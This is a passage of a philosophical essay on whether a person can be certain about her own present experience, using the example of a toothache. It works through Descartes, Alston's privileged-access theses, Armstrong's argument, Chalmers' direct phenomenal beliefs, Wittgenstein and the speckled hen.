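# Certainty about one's own consciousness and what it shows about the mind

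## What does it mean to know one's own experience with certainty?

Many people, including many philosophers, hold that each person knows his or her own present experience with a certainty that nothing else allows. Pain is the usual example. A woman with a toothache may be wrong about the tooth, since the pain can come from a neighbouring tooth or an inflamed sinus. She may blame a cavity when the cause is grinding her teeth at night. She probably has no opinion about the events in her brain, and any opinion she formed could be mistaken. But it is hard to see how she could be wrong that it hurts. If the dentist finds nothing, she has reason to look elsewhere for the cause, but hardly a reason to conclude that she was never in pain.

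Some philosophers have argued from this certainty that the mind is not physical or that reality is fundamentally mental. Others think the certainty is itself a mistake. Judging between these views requires some definitions. An experience is a conscious state, such as feeling a pain or tasting coffee, that there is something it is like to be in. What an experience is like is its phenomenal character, and a belief about the phenomenal character of one's own present experience is a phenomenal belief. Introspection is the way of learning about one's own present mind that no one else can use. The woman and her dentist can both study the X-ray, but only she can introspect the ache. Certainty is the highest standing a belief can have, and no possible evidence or sceptical scenario, however far-fetched, could undermine a belief that has it.

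### Descartes and the demon

The far-fetched scenarios come from René Descartes, who in the *Meditations* of 1641 looked for a belief that would survive every reason for doubt. He noted that the senses sometimes mislead, that dreams can be as convincing as waking life, and that an all-powerful creator might even have made him so that he goes wrong whenever he adds two and three. To keep these doubts in view, he imagined a supremely powerful and cunning demon bent on deceiving him about everything, even the existence of the sky, the earth and his own hands.

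Descartes cannot doubt that he exists, even if the demon is deceiving him, because he must exist to be deceived. His *Principles of Philosophy* (1644) makes the same point by arguing that it is contradictory for someone to suppose that he does not exist while he is thinking. Philosophers call this argument the cogito, from the Latin for "I think". On the reading that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) treats as standard, a person can be certain both that he is thinking and that he exists, but only while he attends carefully to his own thoughts.

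Descartes soon widened the word "thought" to cover everything that people are aware of as happening within them, including sensations. "I am walking, therefore I exist" is a good inference only if "walking" names the awareness of walking, because someone who seems to be walking may be asleep in bed. In the same way, he might be dreaming the light, noise and heat around him, but it would still be true that he seemed to see, hear and feel them.

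The cogito works because to doubt that one is thinking is already to think, but a woman who doubts that she has a toothache does not thereby get one. Alston (1971), in *Varieties of Privileged Access*, quotes the nineteenth-century philosopher Sir William Hamilton, who argued that a doubt about the existence of consciousness could exist only in consciousness, and so would annihilate itself. Some philosophers disagree, but even if Hamilton was right, his argument shows the doubter only that she is conscious of something. If she is certain that what she feels is a pain, and not a tingle or a chill, her certainty must have some other source.

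Descartes treated sensations as the harder case. In section 66 of the first part of the *Principles*, he allowed that people can clearly perceive their sensations, emotions and appetites, provided their judgements include "no more than what is strictly contained in our perception", meaning only what they are inwardly aware of. He added that this rule is very difficult to follow, at least with sensations. From early childhood, people judge that the colours they see belong to things outside them, and that those things resemble the sensation. They have done this for so long that they mistake the judgement for part of seeing. People also think of a pain as being in the foot or the hand, but Descartes denied that feeling it there makes it certain that anything of the kind exists there.

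Descartes calls a perception clear when it is present and open to the attentive mind. It is distinct when it is also so sharply separated from everything else that it contains only what is clear. (Jonathan Bennett's English version of the *Principles* uses "vivid" for "clear" and "clear" for "distinct".) Descartes's example is severe pain, which is extremely clear but often not distinct, because the sufferer confuses it with an obscure judgement about something in the sore spot.

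When someone has a toothache, the belief that might be certain includes much less than "my tooth hurts". It leaves out the tooth and any claim about where in the body something is happening, so it is roughly the belief that she feels like this. She could judge more than the feeling contains without noticing. According to Descartes, nearly everyone does this with colours and thinks the resulting belief is beyond doubt.

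### Feeling sure

Feeling sure of something is not enough to know it with certainty. Alston points out that small children often cannot imagine that their parents are mistaken, and that religious fanatics sometimes cannot doubt the tenets of their sect. Nobody thinks this inability puts them in a better position to know things. If people were unable to doubt their own pains only because of some weakness in human critical thinking, or because they were partial to their own case, that inability would not put them in a better position to know either.

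Certainty, in the sense that matters here, means being entitled to complete assurance. Alston observed that this entitlement comes in degrees, from the strongest warrant conceivable down to the strongest one could reasonably ask for in a given subject. The certainty defined above is the highest degree. The philosopher A. C. Ewing, whom Alston quotes, held a somewhat lower standard. He saw no contradiction in supposing that he might make mistakes in introspection, but still thought he ought to be absolutely certain that he felt warm. Scholars disagree about exactly what Descartes was after, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology* he required at least an unshakable conviction. The certainty defined above also requires that the conviction deserve to be unshakable.

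### Four ways to be safe from error

Alston collected passages from Descartes, Locke, Hume, Brentano and several twentieth-century philosophers, all claiming that people's knowledge of their own minds is in some way especially secure. He noticed that they were making different claims, and he sorted these using a familiar analysis of knowledge, on which a person knows something when it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. The claims differ in which of these conditions guarantees which others.

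- Infallibility: the belief guarantees the truth. If the woman believes that she is in pain, then she is in pain, and it is logically impossible that she should be wrong.
- Self-intimation, which Alston called omniscience: the truth guarantees the knowledge. If she is in pain, she knows it, and no ache can go on behind her back while she watches a film.
- Indubitability: once she believes it, nobody, herself included, could have any grounds for doubt. A brain scan without the activity that usually goes with pain would count for nothing against her.
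- Incorrigibility: once she believes it, nobody else could show that she is wrong. The dentist may suspect that a nervous patient has mistaken fear for pain, but he can never prove it.

Infallibility and self-intimation are easy to confuse. If people are infallible about their own minds, all their beliefs about their mental states are true, but they may have states they don't notice, just as a smoke alarm that never rings without a fire may stay silent through some fires. If their mental states are self-intimating, they notice every state they are in, but they may also believe they are in states they are not in, like an alarm that rings at every fire and also when someone burns the toast. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* makes the same distinction.

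Indubitability is weaker than infallibility, because it allows for an error that nobody could have reason to suspect. Incorrigibility is weaker still. A. J. Ayer defended something like it when he wrote that a person may not be infallible about his present thoughts and feelings, "but still his word is sovereign". The older literature uses these terms inconsistently. Norman Malcolm and Sydney Shoemaker wrote "incorrigible" for what Alston called infallible, Thomas Nagel used the same word for omniscience, and David Armstrong treated "incorrigible" and "indubitable" as synonyms.

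A belief can be guaranteed to be true without the believer being certain of it. Suppose someone decides by tossing a coin that 8,191 is a prime number. The belief could not have been false, because 8,191 is necessarily prime, but nobody would call the coin-tosser certain. This is a reason to hesitate over Alston's view that when merely holding a belief guarantees its truth, the believer has the best justification there could be. The guarantee has to support the believer's judgment in some way, and here it does not. So even a proof that beliefs about one's own pain cannot be false would not, by itself, prove that people are certain of their pains.

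Alston himself preferred a more modest claim, which he called self-warrant: a person's belief about her own current mental state is always justified, though it may be false. This fits ordinary practice fairly well. If someone says she feels disturbed, it sounds odd to ask for her evidence, and she would not know how to answer. Alston expanded his list to 34 theses by varying the sort of impossibility involved (logical, or based on laws of nature or on norms for belief) and by adding qualifications such as "usually" and "in normal conditions". He complained that critics of privileged access refute one or two of these and assume they have refuted them all. The complaint is fair, but careless defenders also confuse the theses. Self-warrant is worth having, but anyone who accepts it in place of infallibility and indubitability has given up certainty, because a justified belief that may be false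 could still be the demon's deception.

### How much of the mind

Ordinary examples show that the strong claims are false of the mind as a whole. Alston described an overprotective mother who keeps her daughter out of society to stop her from becoming a rival. The mother sincerely denies this and says that she only wants to keep her daughter from harm. She does not know about her own desire, and the motive she credits herself with is not the real one, or not the whole of it. Other people may have good grounds for doubting her account, and might even be able to show that it is wrong, so it is neither indubitable nor incorrigible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a simpler case. Kate trusts her mother, but believes her therapist when he tells her that she distrusts her mother. So she has a false belief about her own attitude, and does not know the attitude she really has.

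Few if any philosophers now claim that people are infallible or omniscient about all their mental states. Those who want to keep part of the old claim narrow it in two ways. They can restrict it to beliefs reached through introspection, which excludes Kate's belief, because she took her therapist's word for it. They can also restrict it to present experience, leaving out desires, attitudes and character, as Frank Jackson did in 1973 when he defended infallibility about current phenomenal states only. The mother's unacknowledged rivalry is then no counterexample, because it is not a feeling she is having at the moment.

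Even in this reduced form, infallibility is unpopular. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers and psychologists reject it almost uniformly. The most common view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is probably that knowledge of one's own mind is more secure than knowledge of the outside world, even if it is not absolutely certain. But the question about present experience is not settled. Several contemporary philosophers hold that people have acquaintance with their own sensations, meaning a direct awareness that does not depend on awareness of anything else, and that this removes sources of error that affect perception. Giustina's *Routledge Handbook of Introspection* (2026) has separate chapters on acquaintance, privileged access and scepticism about introspection.

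### Existence, kind and nature

A person with a toothache might be certain of three different things. The first is the experience's existence, or that some experience is occurring. The second is its kind, such as a dull, throbbing pain. The third is its nature, or what pain fundamentally is, whether a process in the brain, a state of an immaterial soul or something else.

Someone who is certain what kind of experience she is having is also certain that she is having one, since nobody can have a throbbing pain without having some experience. But she can be certain that she is having an experience without being certain what kind it is, as the trouble with extending the cogito to sensations has shown. Some claims about kind also commit her to more than others. "It hurts" commits her to little, "it throbs" commits her to rather more, and "it is worse than it was an hour ago" goes beyond present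 experience because it relies on memory. She might well be certain of the first and unsure of the others.

Recognising an experience with certainty is different from knowing its nature. People could tell water from wine for thousands of years before anyone knew that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen. It would not be surprising if a person could likewise recognise pain infallibly without knowing what it is. Some philosophers think experience is special because having an experience puts a person in a position to know what that experience essentially is. This is the thesis of revelation, which Liu distinguishes from similar claims in *Revelation and the Appearance/Reality Distinction*. It is much stronger than the claim that a person can be certain that an experience exists or what kind it is. Anyone who wants to argue from that certainty to a theory of the mind needs either revelation or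 another premise that supports the same inference.

The main theories differ chiefly over the nature of experience. Physicalism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical or wholly fixed by the physical. On the simplest version, a toothache is something happening in the nervous system. Dualism is the view that minds or experiences are something over and above the physical. Its most famous defender is Descartes, who found that he could doubt that any physical body existed but could not doubt his own thinking. Idealists hold that reality is fundamentally mental, so teeth and brains depend on minds or consist of something mental. Panpsychists hold that experience is present in the basic constituents of matter, presumably in a much simpler form than a toothache.

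Illusionists, unlike the others, also dispute existence and kind. *The illusion of conscious experience* defines illusionism as the thesis that phenomenal consciousness does not exist even though it seems to, and describes it as a minority view. An illusionist can accept that the woman in the dentist's chair is not pretending, and that something in her makes her groan and reach for the painkillers. On this view, she lacks the phenomenal character that introspection leads her to think she has. Beghetto (2023), in *The Realist Dilemma*, explains that, according to strong illusionists, introspection detects ordinary physical properties and misrepresents them as phenomenal. Weak illusionists accept that phenomenal character exists and say only that it misleadingly seems non-physical. Illusionists are usually physicalists, but some realists about phenomenal character are physicalists too, while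 others think that phenomenal character refutes physicalism.

### Appearance and reality

The toothache looks safe from the demon because a pain that seems to hurt does hurt. When people are mistaken about other things, there is a gap between how a thing seems and how it is, as when a straight stick looks bent in water. The demon uses that gap to supply the appearance without the reality, but pain seems to have no such gap. The no-gap thesis extends this to all experience, holding that an experience is however it seems to the person having it. The label comes from Beghetto, who quotes John Searle's version, that with consciousness "the existence of the appearance is the reality". She also cites Saul Kripke, who argued that anyone whose situation is, as far as they can tell, the same as that of a person in pain is in pain. If the thesis is true, strong illusionism is false, so illusionists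 deny it.

The word "seems" causes trouble because it can describe how something feels or what someone believes, and the feeling and the belief can each occur without the other. Liu illustrates this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal to a viewer who has measured them, though she does not believe that they are.

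In the felt sense of seeming, for the woman's pain to seem throbbing is for her to feel it as throbbing, which is just to have a throbbing pain. Understood this way, the no-gap thesis is very hard to deny unless one is an illusionist. But it is of little use to someone seeking certainty, because it isn't about belief. An infant presumably has pains that feel to the infant exactly as they are, yet may have no beliefs about them.

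On the believed reading, an experience has a certain phenomenal character if and only if its owner believes that it has. This combines infallibility and self-intimation, and Liu calls it contentious. Busy people can fail to notice that they are anxious, and people who think of themselves as calm can sincerely deny that they are angry. She finds it plausible that someone who is attentive, and whose expectations are not distorting her judgement, will be disposed to believe that her experience is as it feels, and will normally know it. But this weaker claim allows exceptions, so it does not rule out a demon deceiving someone about her own experience.

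Liu also finds in Nagel a version of the thesis about nature, which holds that there is nothing more to an experience than what it is like to have it. This would be a problem for a physicalist who identifies pain with a brain process, since a brain process has many features that are not part of how pain feels.

I suspect that the no-gap slogan appeals to people largely because it is nearly a truism on the felt reading, and that they then use it to support conclusions about belief or about the nature of experience, where it is far from a truism. The demon cannot take away the woman's toothache and leave her feeling it. Whether he could leave her feeling one thing while sincerely believing she felt another is a separate question, and the certainty of phenomenal beliefs depends on the answer.

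## Can a belief about one's own pain be false?

A man who expects a burn but is touched with an ice cube may think for a moment that it burns. Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, lists such a case among the apparent counterexamples that have turned philosophers against infallibility. Gertler, in *Renewed Acquaintance*, discusses a version she takes from Sydney Shoemaker, in which fraternity members blindfold a recruit, tell him that a razor is about to cut his throat, and then hold an icicle against it. He cries out, apparently believing that he is in pain.

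If he believed he was in pain but felt only cold, he had a false phenomenal belief. But expecting pain may have made the cold hurt, in which case his belief was true, or he may have cried out in terror without forming any belief about what he felt. Gertler assumes that he was not in pain, and it is hard to see how anyone could check. Asking him afterwards would not settle it, because by then he would know about the icicle, and that could affect his memory just as the talk of a razor affected his expectations.

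Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, use a case from David Rosenthal that is harder to explain away. A dentist drills into an anaesthetised tooth. The patient at first takes the feeling for a dull pain, then realises it is only pressure. The feeling need not have changed when she revised her judgement, and if it did not, one of her two judgements was false. A defender of infallibility has to say that the feeling did change, here and in every similar case. That is possible, but few people would believe it unless they were already committed to infallibility.

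Giustina and Kriegel trace the patient's error to the classification of the feeling, not to the feeling itself. They point out that a hungry person can introspect her hunger by just attending to the feeling (thing-introspection), or she can introspect that she is hungry (fact-introspection). Only fact-introspection needs the concept of hunger, and applying that concept groups her present feeling with many others that she is not having now. Someone who drinks from an Orangina can that turns out to hold chocolate milk may be too surprised to classify the taste, though she is certainly aware of it.

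Giustina and Kriegel predict that whenever introspection goes wrong, the person has misapplied a concept. In perception, a person can mistake some other flying creature for a butterfly, but she can also hallucinate a creature where there is nothing. If Giustina and Kriegel are right, introspection has no counterpart to hallucination, so a person who introspects a feeling does have one. But to believe that one is in pain is to classify what one feels, so that belief still seems open to the patient's mistake.

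### Distinct existences

People can argue about examples one at a time for ever. In 1963 the Australian philosopher David Armstrong published an argument that does not depend on any of them. He credited it to J. J. C. Smart, and it rests on a principle of Hume's. Barz, in *Infallibility, Acquaintance, and Phenomenal Concepts*, sets it out in three steps, which come to this:

1. If two things are distinct, one can exist without the other.
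2. A belief about an experience is distinct from the experience, even when the belief is true.
3. So someone can have the belief without having the experience.

Anyone in the position that step 3 describes has a false belief about her own experience.

"Distinct" has to mean more than "not identical". Barz gives the example of a wooden cross, which is not identical to its crossbar, since the two differ in weight. But if someone removes the crossbar, only a pole is left. Two things are distinct in the relevant sense only if they do not overlap and neither is part of the other. Hume's principle is plausible on that reading, so the argument depends on whether a belief and the experience it is about are distinct in this way.

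Armstrong thought that a pain and the belief that one is in pain are distinct, because introspecting an experience means judging that it is of some sort, which requires concepts. Barz explains that a judgement consists of concepts, and a concept normally doesn't contain the thing it stands for, just as the word "tree" doesn't contain bark. So the belief that one is in pain contains the concept of pain but not the pain itself.

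Armstrong did not show that anyone has ever been wrong about being in pain, or that such errors are likely. But Descartes's demon needs only the possibility. If the demon could produce the belief in someone who feels nothing, then the belief does not survive every sceptical scenario, and it is not certain. The argument also works in the other direction, as Barz notes in a later article. If belief and experience are distinct, a person can have a pain without believing that she has it, so pains are not self-intimating either. (Kurt Baier had argued in 1962 that people must be fallible about their pains if the mind is physical. Armstrong, a physicalist, was content to accept that.)

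Frank Jackson rejected Hume's principle. He pointed out that a husband is distinct from his wife, yet "I am a husband" entails "I have a wife". But the man could have existed without his wife. He just would not have been a husband, because "husband" means a man who has a wife. To save infallibility in this way, Jackson would need to show that having a belief about pain involves the pain in a similar way. Philosophers who defend infallibility today try to show something like this without rejecting Hume's principle. They deny that the belief is always distinct from the experience.

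### A belief with the feeling inside it

Acquaintance theorists start from Bertrand Russell's 1912 account, which describes acquaintance as direct awareness that does not rely on inference or on any knowledge of truths. Russell looked at his table and found that he could doubt whether the table existed, but not whether its appearance did. He concluded that he was acquainted with the appearance and not with the table. He took the appearance to be a sense datum, an object that the mind produces in response to the world and that really has the colour it seems to have. He also held that someone who sees a colour knows it "perfectly and completely". Duncan (2021) explains in *Acquaintance* that Russell's successors keep the idea of direct awareness, but most of them drop sense data and the claim that such knowledge is complete.

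Gertler defends a modest version, on which only some introspective judgements have special standing. She holds that these judgements are connected to the experience they are about more closely than by cause and effect, that their justification depends only on the person's conscious states at the time, and that they are better justified than any judgement about the world that lacks these features. A few mistaken introspective judgements therefore do not refute her.

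Chalmers gives a detailed account of how a belief could be tied to a feeling more closely than by cause and effect. He begins with concepts. A person looking at a tomato can think of her experience as the kind that tomatoes usually cause in people, or simply as "this quality", whatever it may turn out to be. She can also think of it in terms of what it is like, which requires a phenomenal concept. People normally gain such a concept by having the experience.

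Chalmers uses Jackson's story of Mary to show that a phenomenal concept is not just another way of thinking "this". Mary is an imaginary scientist who has learned all the physical facts about colour vision without ever seeing any colours. When she first sees something red, she learns something she could express as "this quality is R", where R is her new concept of what seeing red is like. She could not have worked this out beforehand, because as far as she knew, the quality she was experiencing might have been the one that other people get from grass. Chalmers compares her to someone who is about to see Jill's favourite shape. That person can think "her favourite is this shape" as soon as Jill holds it up, but it is a further thought that this shape is a circle.

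Chalmers then asks what makes R a concept of that particular quality. He imagines a twin who is physically exactly like Mary, but tomatoes look to her the way grass looks to Mary. When the twins first see a tomato, each forms a concept of what seeing it is like, and the two concepts differ. Since the twins and their surroundings are physically the same, the natural explanation is that the concepts differ because the experiences do. Chalmers doubts that anyone can conceive of the concept changing while the experience stayed the same. He concludes that when Mary attends to the quality, it becomes part of the concept and helps determine the concept's content, rather than merely causing her to form it. He calls such a concept a direct phenomenal concept, and suggests picturing it as having a slot that the quality fills.

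Chalmers admits that he has no knockdown argument for this account. He also assumes throughout that experiences have phenomenal character and that nobody could define it in physical terms, so the account will not persuade an illusionist. If we grant the assumption, the last step is for a person to apply the concept to the experience she took it from. Suppose a woman attends to her toothache, forms a concept, R, from its quality, and thinks "this is R". Both "this" and "R" come from the same act of attention, so they must pick out the same quality, and the belief cannot be false. Chalmers calls it a direct phenomenal belief, and he describes such beliefs as "incorrigible", by which he means infallible. As he points out, these beliefs are true by definition, but he still has to argue that people have them.

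If people do have such beliefs, Armstrong's argument does not apply to them, because the ache is part of the belief, as the crossbar is part of the cross. Without the ache, the woman would have no belief that this is R, true or false. Katalin Balog, whose view Barz discusses, explains a similar idea by comparing it to quotation. When someone writes the word "tree" in quotation marks to talk about the word, the expression contains the word it refers to. Balog thinks a concept can contain an experience in much the same way.

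Chalmers can also explain the error of the man who mistakes cold for heat. If the man formed a concept by attending to his sensation, it was a concept of cold, and he was right to believe that he was having that sensation. His mistake was to apply the concept of heat, which he already had.

Gertler describes how someone might form such a belief. She starts from Eric Schwitzgebel's worry about two senses of "seems", one for how an experience feels and the other for what the person believes about it. She accepts that a judgement expresses what the person is inclined to believe, and that this does not always match the feeling. Her remedy is extreme caution, which means giving up every belief about the experience that could be false, such as the belief that a pinch caused it, until the feeling alone determines what the person is still inclined to believe. Gertler invites readers to pinch themselves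 and try this, and reports that she finds it nearly impossible to doubt that her own experience has the quality it seems to have.

That only shows that she feels sure. She has a better argument, about what evidence could undermine the belief. If she had good reason to suspect that an evil genius was causing her visual experiences, she would no longer be justified in believing there is a table in front of her. But if she suspected the evil genius of causing the pinching sensation, she would be just as justified as before in believing that she had it.

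### Where the guarantee runs out

Chalmers allows that some beliefs about one's own experience can be false. When the woman with the toothache thinks "I am in pain", she is applying a concept she has had since childhood, and Chalmers says that beliefs of this sort are almost certainly fallible. She may also be wrong if she forms a concept from the ache on the left side of her jaw and applies it to the ache on the right, or if she believes that she is not in pain. And most experiences pass without anyone attending to them, so people have no direct phenomenal beliefs about them.

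A person can even be wrong about whether her belief is a direct phenomenal belief, the infallible kind. Chalmers imagines a woman, Nancy, who attends to a patch of colour in her visual field as if to pick out one exact shade. She has not noticed that the left half of the patch is a slightly different red from the right. Because there is no single shade to pick out, no quality she is experiencing becomes part of her concept, and she may end up with a concept of an intermediate shade that she is not experiencing. If Nancy has read some philosophy, she may well think, wrongly, that she has a direct phenomenal belief.

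A belief can be infallible without being certain, as the coin-tosser's belief about 8,191 showed. Chalmers makes the same point about mathematical beliefs, so he appeals to acquaintance, rather than infallibility, to show that direct phenomenal beliefs are justified. He claims only that acquaintance gives them some justification, which gross confusion could override.

Chalmers suspects that failures like Nancy's occur only when a person's attention does not settle on any one quality. But a person can't always tell whether her attention has settled. He thinks that demanding infallibility about this too would probably be too much, and he may be right, since someone can know a thing without knowing that she knows it. Still, the demon can give the woman a false belief that she takes to be a direct phenomenal belief, even though he can't give her a direct phenomenal belief that is false.

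### "I am here now"

The thought "I am here now" is true whenever anyone thinks it, because "here" means wherever the thinker is. A lost hiker can therefore be sure of it, but for the same reason it does not help her find the path. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, dismisses infallible judgements about one's present mental states as "banal cases of self-fulfillment". If he is right, "this is R" is about as little help to the woman with the toothache as "I am here now" is to the hiker.

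Chalmers replies that the two thoughts differ in how much they rule out. "I am here" is true in nearly every situation a thinker might be in, so it gives her hardly any information. Mary's belief that this is R is false in most situations, because in most of them she is having some other colour experience.

Barz agrees that some judgements of this kind are infallible but does not think acquaintance explains why. He considers the sentence "I am uttering 'shoo-be-doo-be-doo' now", where the quoted phrase refers to the very syllables the speaker is producing. The utterance is self-verifying, meaning that it could not exist without being true, and nobody would explain this by an especially intimate awareness of nonsense syllables. Barz thinks "I am having this experience" is self-verifying in the same way. He adds that a person who judges "I am not having this experience" relies on acquaintance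 just as much, and is wrong. A zombie, a physical duplicate of a person that has no experience, might truly judge without acquaintance that it is thinking a certain thought.

This is a good objection to the idea that acquaintance guarantees truth, but it also makes Schwitzgebel's complaint look less serious. It is a real fact about the speaker that she is uttering those syllables, since she might have kept quiet or said something else. A belief can verify itself and still be informative. Descartes's "I exist" is banal in the same way, but the demon cannot make him believe it falsely.

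The remaining question is how informative the woman's belief is. Barz points out that a concept containing an experience could refer either to that experience or to a kind it belongs to. If it refers to the experience itself, he can find no way for the belief to be false, but the belief then amounts to little more than "I am having the experience I am having", which is hardly more informative than "I am here". If it refers to a kind, the belief is more informative but can be false. An experience of a ripe tomato belongs to many kinds, since it is an experience of red and also of a certain slightly irregular shape. To form a concept of any one kind, a person must ignore everything else about the experience. She might attend to the shape, smooth out its irregularities without noticing, and form the concept of a perfect circle, which is not true of the experience she formed it from.

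Barz concedes that this is extremely unlikely to happen to a normal human being. Chalmers could also say that the tidied concept was never a direct concept, since a direct concept matches the quality by definition. But that only puts the woman in Nancy's position, because she would not know that she had tidied the concept.

### Does she know anything?

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James remarked that if having feelings were enough to make someone a psychologist, babies in the cradle would be psychologists, and infallible ones. A psychologist also has to name, classify and compare her feelings, and she can make mistakes in doing so. Armstrong agreed that introspection involves classifying an experience, "in however rudimentary a way". On this view, a person who has stripped out every classification has only the feeling, as the baby does, and not an especially safe piece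 of knowledge.

Chalmers would say that a direct phenomenal concept does classify experiences. While the woman's ache lasts, she can wonder whether her sister has ever felt R, and her answer can be wrong. The concept may disappear with the ache, but it is still a concept, just as one formed moments before death would be.

Ernest Sosa, whose objection Gertler discusses, holds that having the concept of a feeling partly consists in being able to tell whether the feeling is present. It would be odd to say that someone had the concept of a pinching sensation if she regularly mixed up pinches and tickles. Gertler agrees that anyone who has the concept will have the ability, but she thinks Sosa has the explanation backwards, and that people can recognise pinches because they know what pinches are like.

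If Sosa is right, a person's knowledge of her present pain depends on how she would judge other sensations in other circumstances. How she would judge them is not part of what she is feeling, and the demon could deceive her about it. If Gertler is right, everything she needs for that knowledge could be present in the moment. Gertler's explanation is more natural, but she admits that she gives no analysis of what it is to grasp what a feeling is like.

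In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein denied that anyone can properly be said to know that he is in pain, except perhaps as a joke. People speak of knowing something when there is something to find out and they could get it wrong. Wittgenstein thought a person could not be wrong about being in pain, so "I know I am in pain" adds nothing to "I am in pain".

Wittgenstein was right that people seldom say "I know I am in pain", but they may avoid saying it because it is too obvious, not because it makes no sense. Rosenthal's dental patient also found something out when she realised that she was feeling pressure and not pain. Some beliefs really cannot be false, such as a person's belief that she exists, but it would be strange to infer that nobody knows that she exists.

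Another of Wittgenstein's examples is more troublesome. A man says "But I know how tall I am!" and puts his hand on top of his head to prove it. He has indicated his height, but he has not shown that he knows what it is. Gertler takes the example seriously because it suggests that a thought can be guaranteed to fit its object precisely because the thought contains no information about that object. Chalmers offers an explanation of why pain differs from height. If someone looks at a two-metre object that appears to be one metre tall, any conception of its height she forms by looking will be of one metre, so the appearance supplies the content, not the height. A pain has no separate appearance that could supply the content instead.

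Wittgenstein imagines a man who keeps a diary and writes "S" whenever he has a certain sensation. The man cannot explain to anyone else what "S" means. He fixed his attention on the sensation when it first occurred and resolved to use the sign for it. Wittgenstein asks what would make his later uses of the sign correct. Whatever seems right to the man will count as right, and Wittgenstein concludes that there is no such thing as using the sign correctly in this case.

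Chalmers answers that the diarist can have the concept without being able to recognise the sensation again. There only has to be a fact about which sensations the concept is true of, and the original sensation can settle that. But the sensation cannot settle it alone. It was perhaps a dull ache, an ache and an unpleasant feeling, all at once, and something has to determine which of these kinds "S" stands for. Chalmers himself says that when two people attend to the same patch of colour, one may form a concept of an exact shade and the other of something broader, and that the difference lies in the rest of their thinking. So what the diarist means by "S" depends partly on something other than the sensation. Chalmers can say, as he does about Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, that such worries apply to all concepts. That is fair, but it means that concepts of one's own sensations are no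 better protected from them than other concepts.

### The speckled hen

A woman looks at a hen in good light and sees all 48 speckles on the side facing her. Nothing about her experience is hidden from her, but she may well judge that she is having an experience of 47 speckles. Barz credits the example to Roderick Chisholm, who published it in 1942.

One might object that she has made no mistake about her experience, because 47 speckles and 48 speckles look the same. Barz replies that one speckle must sometimes make a difference to how things look. Otherwise 48 would look the same as 49, and so on, and a hen with 47 speckles would look just like a hen with a thousand, which it plainly does not.

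Gertler accepts the example but denies that it undermines her view. She never claimed that people can know every feature of their experience by introspection. Similarly, someone can think that people know some mathematics by pure reason without thinking that they can solve every problem that way. A sufficiently cautious viewer would not be inclined to believe that the hen has exactly 48 speckles, and so would not make the mistake.

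This protects Gertler's claim that some introspective judgements are especially secure, but it doesn't explain why most people know at once how many speckles a hen has when it has three but not when it has 48. They see the three speckles no more directly than the 48, and they can attend to either hen for as long as they like. But they can recognise three speckles without counting, and they can't do that with 48. Sosa thinks this sort of ability is part of having the concept, and it seems to make the difference between knowing and not knowing, at least for numbers.

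In *Rationality and Acquaintance in Theories of Introspection*, Stoljar thinks that philosophers can do without acquaintance. On his theory, a rational person who is in a conscious state believes that they are in it, just as a rational person avoids obvious contradictions. This principle holds only when other things are equal, and only if the person cares about the question, can form the belief and has no strong evidence against it. The theory therefore allows for someone who consciously sees a thousand-sided figure but cannot tell it from one with a thousand and one sides. It explains why people are usually right about their own experience, and it covers conscious beliefs as well as sensations. But a principle with so many conditions cannot support certainty.

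Chalmers's method still works on the speckled hen to a limited extent. The viewer can attend to the whole speckled expanse, form a concept directly from how it looks, and think "it looks like this". Her belief will be true, but it will not include the number of speckles.

### Knowledge without belief

If the risk comes from classifying, perhaps the knowledge lies in the awareness that comes first. Duncan explains that Russell took acquaintance to be a kind of knowledge in its own right, one that involves no beliefs or concepts, and not merely a source of knowledge. Most later philosophers thought that acquaintance could at best justify beliefs, but Russell's view has recently found new defenders. Some of them point to languages with two verbs for knowing, such as *kennen* and *wissen* in German, or *connaître* and *savoir* in French. Duncan doubts that this helps, because Russell used "acquaintance"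 as a technical term, and the ordinary verbs do not match it very well. A German speaker can *kennen* a city hundreds of miles away, for instance.

On Giustina and Kriegel's theory, thing-introspection cannot get an experience wrong. They assume that every experience includes an awareness of itself, and that what the experience is like depends on how it presents itself in this awareness. To thing-introspect an experience is just to shift more attention to this awareness. Someone absorbed in a sunset might give four fifths of her attention to the sunset and one fifth to her seeing of it, then reverse the proportions when she introspects. There is no independent fact for her to get wrong, much as a novelist cannot be mistaken about the name of the character she is inventing. This conclusion depends on a theory of consciousness that Giustina and Kriegel say they have not argued for here, so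 it is conditional on that theory.

Such a state may also not deserve to be called knowledge. People normally think of knowledge as an achievement, for which a person can have better or worse grounds, and a feeling that simply happens to someone does not seem to be an achievement. Atiq (2026), in *The Normative Profile of Knowledge by Acquaintance*, replies that this makes acquaintance sound too passive. Acquaintance consists partly in attention, which people can direct for reasons, so it can count as success in doing something. This answer is promising, but if people can succeed in attending, they can presumably also fail, as Nancy did.

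Even if acquaintance is knowledge, it would not give anyone the certainty Descartes was after, because only beliefs can have that kind of certainty. Thing-introspection, like a headache, can be neither true nor false. Giustina and Kriegel recognize this difficulty, so when they call thing-introspection reliable, they mean that if a belief formed with its help is false, the error usually comes from something else. But as soon as the woman in the dentist's chair thinks anything about her pain, she has gone beyond thing-introspection. Giustina and Kriegel allow that a few unusual beliefs, such as "this is like that", might not add any risk of error, but they leave the question open.

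### What the woman can be sure of

Barz arrives at his infallible judgement by starting with the claim that people are never wrong about their own mental states and narrowing it each time he finds a counterexample. If a headache is a certain brain state, a man who trusts a broken scanner could falsely believe that his brain is in that state. He would then be wrong about his own mental state, so Barz has to limit the claim to beliefs that people reach by introspection and express in everyday terms.

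Even "I am in pain" can be false if "pain" means, in part, a state that injury typically causes and that people typically want to be rid of, as many philosophers hold. Barz imagines neuroscientists who stimulate a part of someone's brain that has nothing to do with injury and produce a sensation that feels exactly like pain. On that definition, the subject is mistaken when he reports a pain, though not about how it feels. To protect him from this error, Barz drops the causes of pain from the subject's claim and keeps only the feeling. Barz narrows the claim further in response to the speckled hen and Armstrong's argument, until the subject judges only that he is having this very experience.

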